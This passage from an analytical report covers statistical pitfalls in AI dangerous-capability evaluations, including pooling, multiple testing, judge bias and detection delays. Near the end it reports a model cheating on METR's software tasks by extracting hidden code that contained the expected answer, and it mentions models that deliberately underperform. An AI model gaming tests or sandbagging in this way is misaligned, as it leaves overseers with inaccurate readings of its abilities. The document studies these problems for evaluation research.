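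In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both rates.

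If a developer had set a threshold of 70% for overall performance, the plain average would seem to give a clear answer, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The hierarchical result would be inconclusive, because it is hard to be confident about performance across domains in general after seeing only two that differ this much, however many questions each contains.

Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous capability, because it pulls unusual results towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which domains typically differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The thousands of answers in their example easily outweighed this prior, but the answers from a small test would not. If a model won 15 of 20 comparisons in virology and half its comparisons elsewhere, its estimated win probability in virology would be only about 51% with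 the standard deviation between domains fixed at 0.1, and about 70% with it fixed at 1. An evaluator worried about one domain should therefore register a wide prior for this spread, or analyse the domain separately as well.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A very small test produces a wide interval, so it can make almost anything look equivalent. For example, a model that wins 300 of 600 comparisons counts as equivalent under this rule to one that wins 3 of 10. The fixed-margin equivalence tests described earlier don't have this flaw.

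### Many models or many capabilities

Errors also accumulate when an evaluator tests many models or many capabilities. With a cut-off of 10 and independent tests, the chance that at least one of ten models exactly at the threshold gets the verdict "crossed" is

1 − (10/11)^10 = 61%

The same is true of one model tested in ten domains. To bring the chance back down to 9%, the evaluator would need a cut-off of about 109. Each test would then need about 250 comparisons instead of 120 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a win probability of 0.6.

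Whether that is worthwhile depends on which error matters more. With ten models barely above the threshold, there is also a 61% chance that at least one gets the verdict "not crossed". Raising only the cut-off for "crossed" would make unnecessary safeguards less likely but leave this risk unchanged. If wrongly clearing a model is the worse error, the evaluator should first make the cut-off for "not crossed" stricter.

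The number of models near the threshold also affects how much to trust a definite verdict. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models with 120 comparisons each, where 90 models have a win probability of 0.5 and the other ten have a win probability of 0.6. About eight of the 90 and about eight of the ten will get the verdict "crossed". About half the "crossed" verdicts are then false alarms, although each test errs only 9% of the time at the threshold.

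Luettgau and colleagues write that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by shrinking extreme results, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, and it can hide a dangerous domain, as in the virology example. Simulating the whole set of tests would show how often each kind of error occurs.

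A less obvious form of multiple testing happens when evaluators try several prompts or sets of tools and keep the best score. If a model's true win probability is 0.5 with each of ten setups, and each setup gets 40 comparisons on different tasks, the best of the ten scores will average about 62%. Looking for the best setup is still sensible, since attackers will do the same. Evaluators can avoid the exaggeration by choosing the setup on one group of tasks and testing the model on another.

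### Judges who make mistakes

If judges sometimes pick the worse answer at random, the observed win rate moves towards 50%. For a true win probability of θ and a mistake rate of e, it is

θ × (1 − e) + (1 − θ) × e

If a grader gets 20% of comparisons wrong, a model that should win 60% of them wins only 56%, and the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of concluding "crossed" rises from about 120 to about 330. These mistakes can't move a model's measured rate across a threshold of 0.5, but mistakes can move it across other thresholds. For example, if 5% of a model's outputs are dangerous and the threshold is 10%, a grader who catches 90% of dangerous outputs but also marks 8% of harmless ones as dangerous will report a rate of about 12%.

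Adding data then makes the verdict worse, because the result converges on 12% instead of 5%. A judge with a consistent preference causes the same problem in comparisons with experts. If judges like a model's formatting enough to raise its win rate from 0.5 to 0.55, the model will get the verdict "crossed" in 80% of tests with 470 comparisons, the same rate as a model whose win rate would be 0.55 without that preference.

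*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the quality of two answers from the mistakes of the people and language models that judge them. For each human judge, it estimates a table of how often that person reports a win, a loss or a tie when another verdict was correct. For language models, it estimates position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular position, either first or second.

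Position bias is easy to confuse with quality if a judge sees each pair only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore show the pair in both orders. If d measures how much better the model's answer is, and b is the judge's preference for the first position, then

log-odds of choosing the model's answer when it comes first = 2d + 2b

log-odds of choosing the model's answer when it comes second = 2d − 2b

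Averaging the judge's log-odds over the two presentation orders removes the order bias. For example, a judge might prefer the model's answer by 4 to 1 when it comes first and by 1 to 1 when it comes second. The average of the log-odds corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so an unbiased judge would choose the model's answer about two thirds of the time. A real judge usually gives a choice rather than odds, so the evaluator needs many pairs to estimate the bias.

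Judges should also be able to declare a tie. If ten judges have to pick a side and split five to five, nobody can tell whether they found the answers equally good or had strong opposing opinions. Zhang and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can distinguish these cases.

In a test on 1,000 simulated comparisons, BayesJudge estimated a position bias of 0.01 for a judge designed to be unbiased and 1.40 for one designed to favour the first answer. A bias of 1.40 means that, when two answers are equally good, the judge picks the one shown first about 16 times as often as the other. Ignoring position bias made predictions of new judgements much worse, while ignoring the human judges' mistakes made little difference. This contrast partly reflects how strongly biased the simulated judge was.

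The results on real data were more mixed. SummEval contains ratings of text summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, and Zhang and colleagues added judgements by GPT-4o-mini. They then hid one person's ratings at a time and tried to predict them:

| Method | Correct predictions for experts | Correct predictions for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45% | 65% |
| BayesJudge | 65% | 42% |
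| BayesJudge without the language model | 44% | 69% |

Adding the language model moved the results closer to the experts' standard and further from the crowdworkers'. That may suit a threshold based on expert quality, but the evaluator should decide in advance whose judgement counts. Otherwise she could change a verdict by adding or removing a judge.

BayesJudge corrects language models only for position bias, not for other biases such as favoring longer answers. It also assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes on every task. More fundamentally, if every judge makes the same mistake, their answers will agree and the data will not reveal it. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by including some answers whose quality they have established in another way.

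### Ability that grows between tests

A reliable test can still give a late warning if evaluators use it too rarely, or if it is insensitive to abilities beyond the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this for AI systems that become steadily more dangerous. The test suite has a detection rate r(y) at each level of danger y, and evaluators estimate the system's danger from the highest level they detect. If the threshold is at y* and the system has reached level y_t, the chance that they have missed the crossing is

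exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrating from y* to y_t

With a constant rate of 0.5, for example, the chance of missing a crossing is e^−2.5, or 8%, once the system is five levels beyond the threshold.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. They compare a weak test suite with one that has four times its detection rate. When evaluators detect the crossing, the average delay is 1.5 steps with the weak suite and 0.5 with the strong one. The weak suite misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time.

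The results are much worse if both suites lose most of their sensitivity above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The weak suite then misses the crossing 40% of the time and the strong one about 10%. When a suite's tests stop just past the threshold, evaluators have little chance to detect a crossing they missed at first.

Hard tests are often scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite behind its time horizon estimates to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a human eight hours or more, up from 14.

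In their numerical results, Bova and colleagues vary how sensitive the tests are, but not how often evaluators run them. They say only that, when evaluators see few of the jumps in ability, this can lead to sudden, large underestimates of danger. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that a model starts exactly at expert level and its win probability rises by 0.05 every three months. The evaluator starts testing three months later, using the 40-comparison rule with a cut-off of 10.

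| Months after reaching the threshold | True win probability | "Crossed" at least once, testing every three months | "Crossed", testing once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 21% | No test yet |
| 6 | 0.60 | 56% | No test yet |
| 9 | 0.65 | 87% | No test yet |
| 12 | 0.70 | 98% | 88% |

Testing every three months usually gives a warning at least half a year before the annual test would, but it also produces more false alarms. If the model had stopped improving at exactly 0.5, four tests would give at least one "crossed" verdict 27% of the time. The evaluator can reduce false alarms by confirming a first "crossed" verdict with a larger test, while keeping provisional safeguards in place.

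Bova and colleagues' model leaves out false alarms and puts all danger on a single scale, and they acknowledge that detection rates are hard to estimate from real evaluations. The model is more useful for thinking about where to spend money on tests than for predicting how late a warning will be. They recommend dividing the budget between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones. They warn that competition could leave companies less time for testing, and that staff under pressure might dismiss an early warning as a false alarm.

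### Errors that more results cannot remove

Poor choices of prompt, tools or working time can hide what a model is able to do, and a larger sample does not correct this error. Suppose a model beats experts 60% of the time with good tools but only 45% of the time with the evaluator's tools. With a cut-off of 10, a test with 40 comparisons would wrongly clear this model 21% of the time. A test with 1,000 comparisons would do so 97% of the time, because it estimates the 45% rate more precisely.

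Running the same procedure on a reference model can reveal some of these problems. A model that deliberately underperforms can cause the same error no matter how good the tools are.

Scoring choices can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The last column below compares each result with a hypothetical threshold of 100 hours.

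| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Inconclusive |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published | Crossed, going by the estimate alone |

Each row measures something different, so running more attempts would not show which is right. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success can overstate ability, because real work doesn't usually come with a hidden answer. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it could also bias the estimate if the model cheats more often on tasks it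 can't otherwise solve.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement rather than a statistical rule applied to the time horizon. METR also cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

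METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to measure strong models. Open-ended tasks probably leave less room for exploiting an automatic scorer, but they bring back the problem of judges who disagree or make mistakes.

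An evaluator can at least register how she will treat cheating, fix any flaw the model exploited and rerun the affected tasks, and report "inconclusive" if reasonable ways of scoring the remaining cases give different verdicts.
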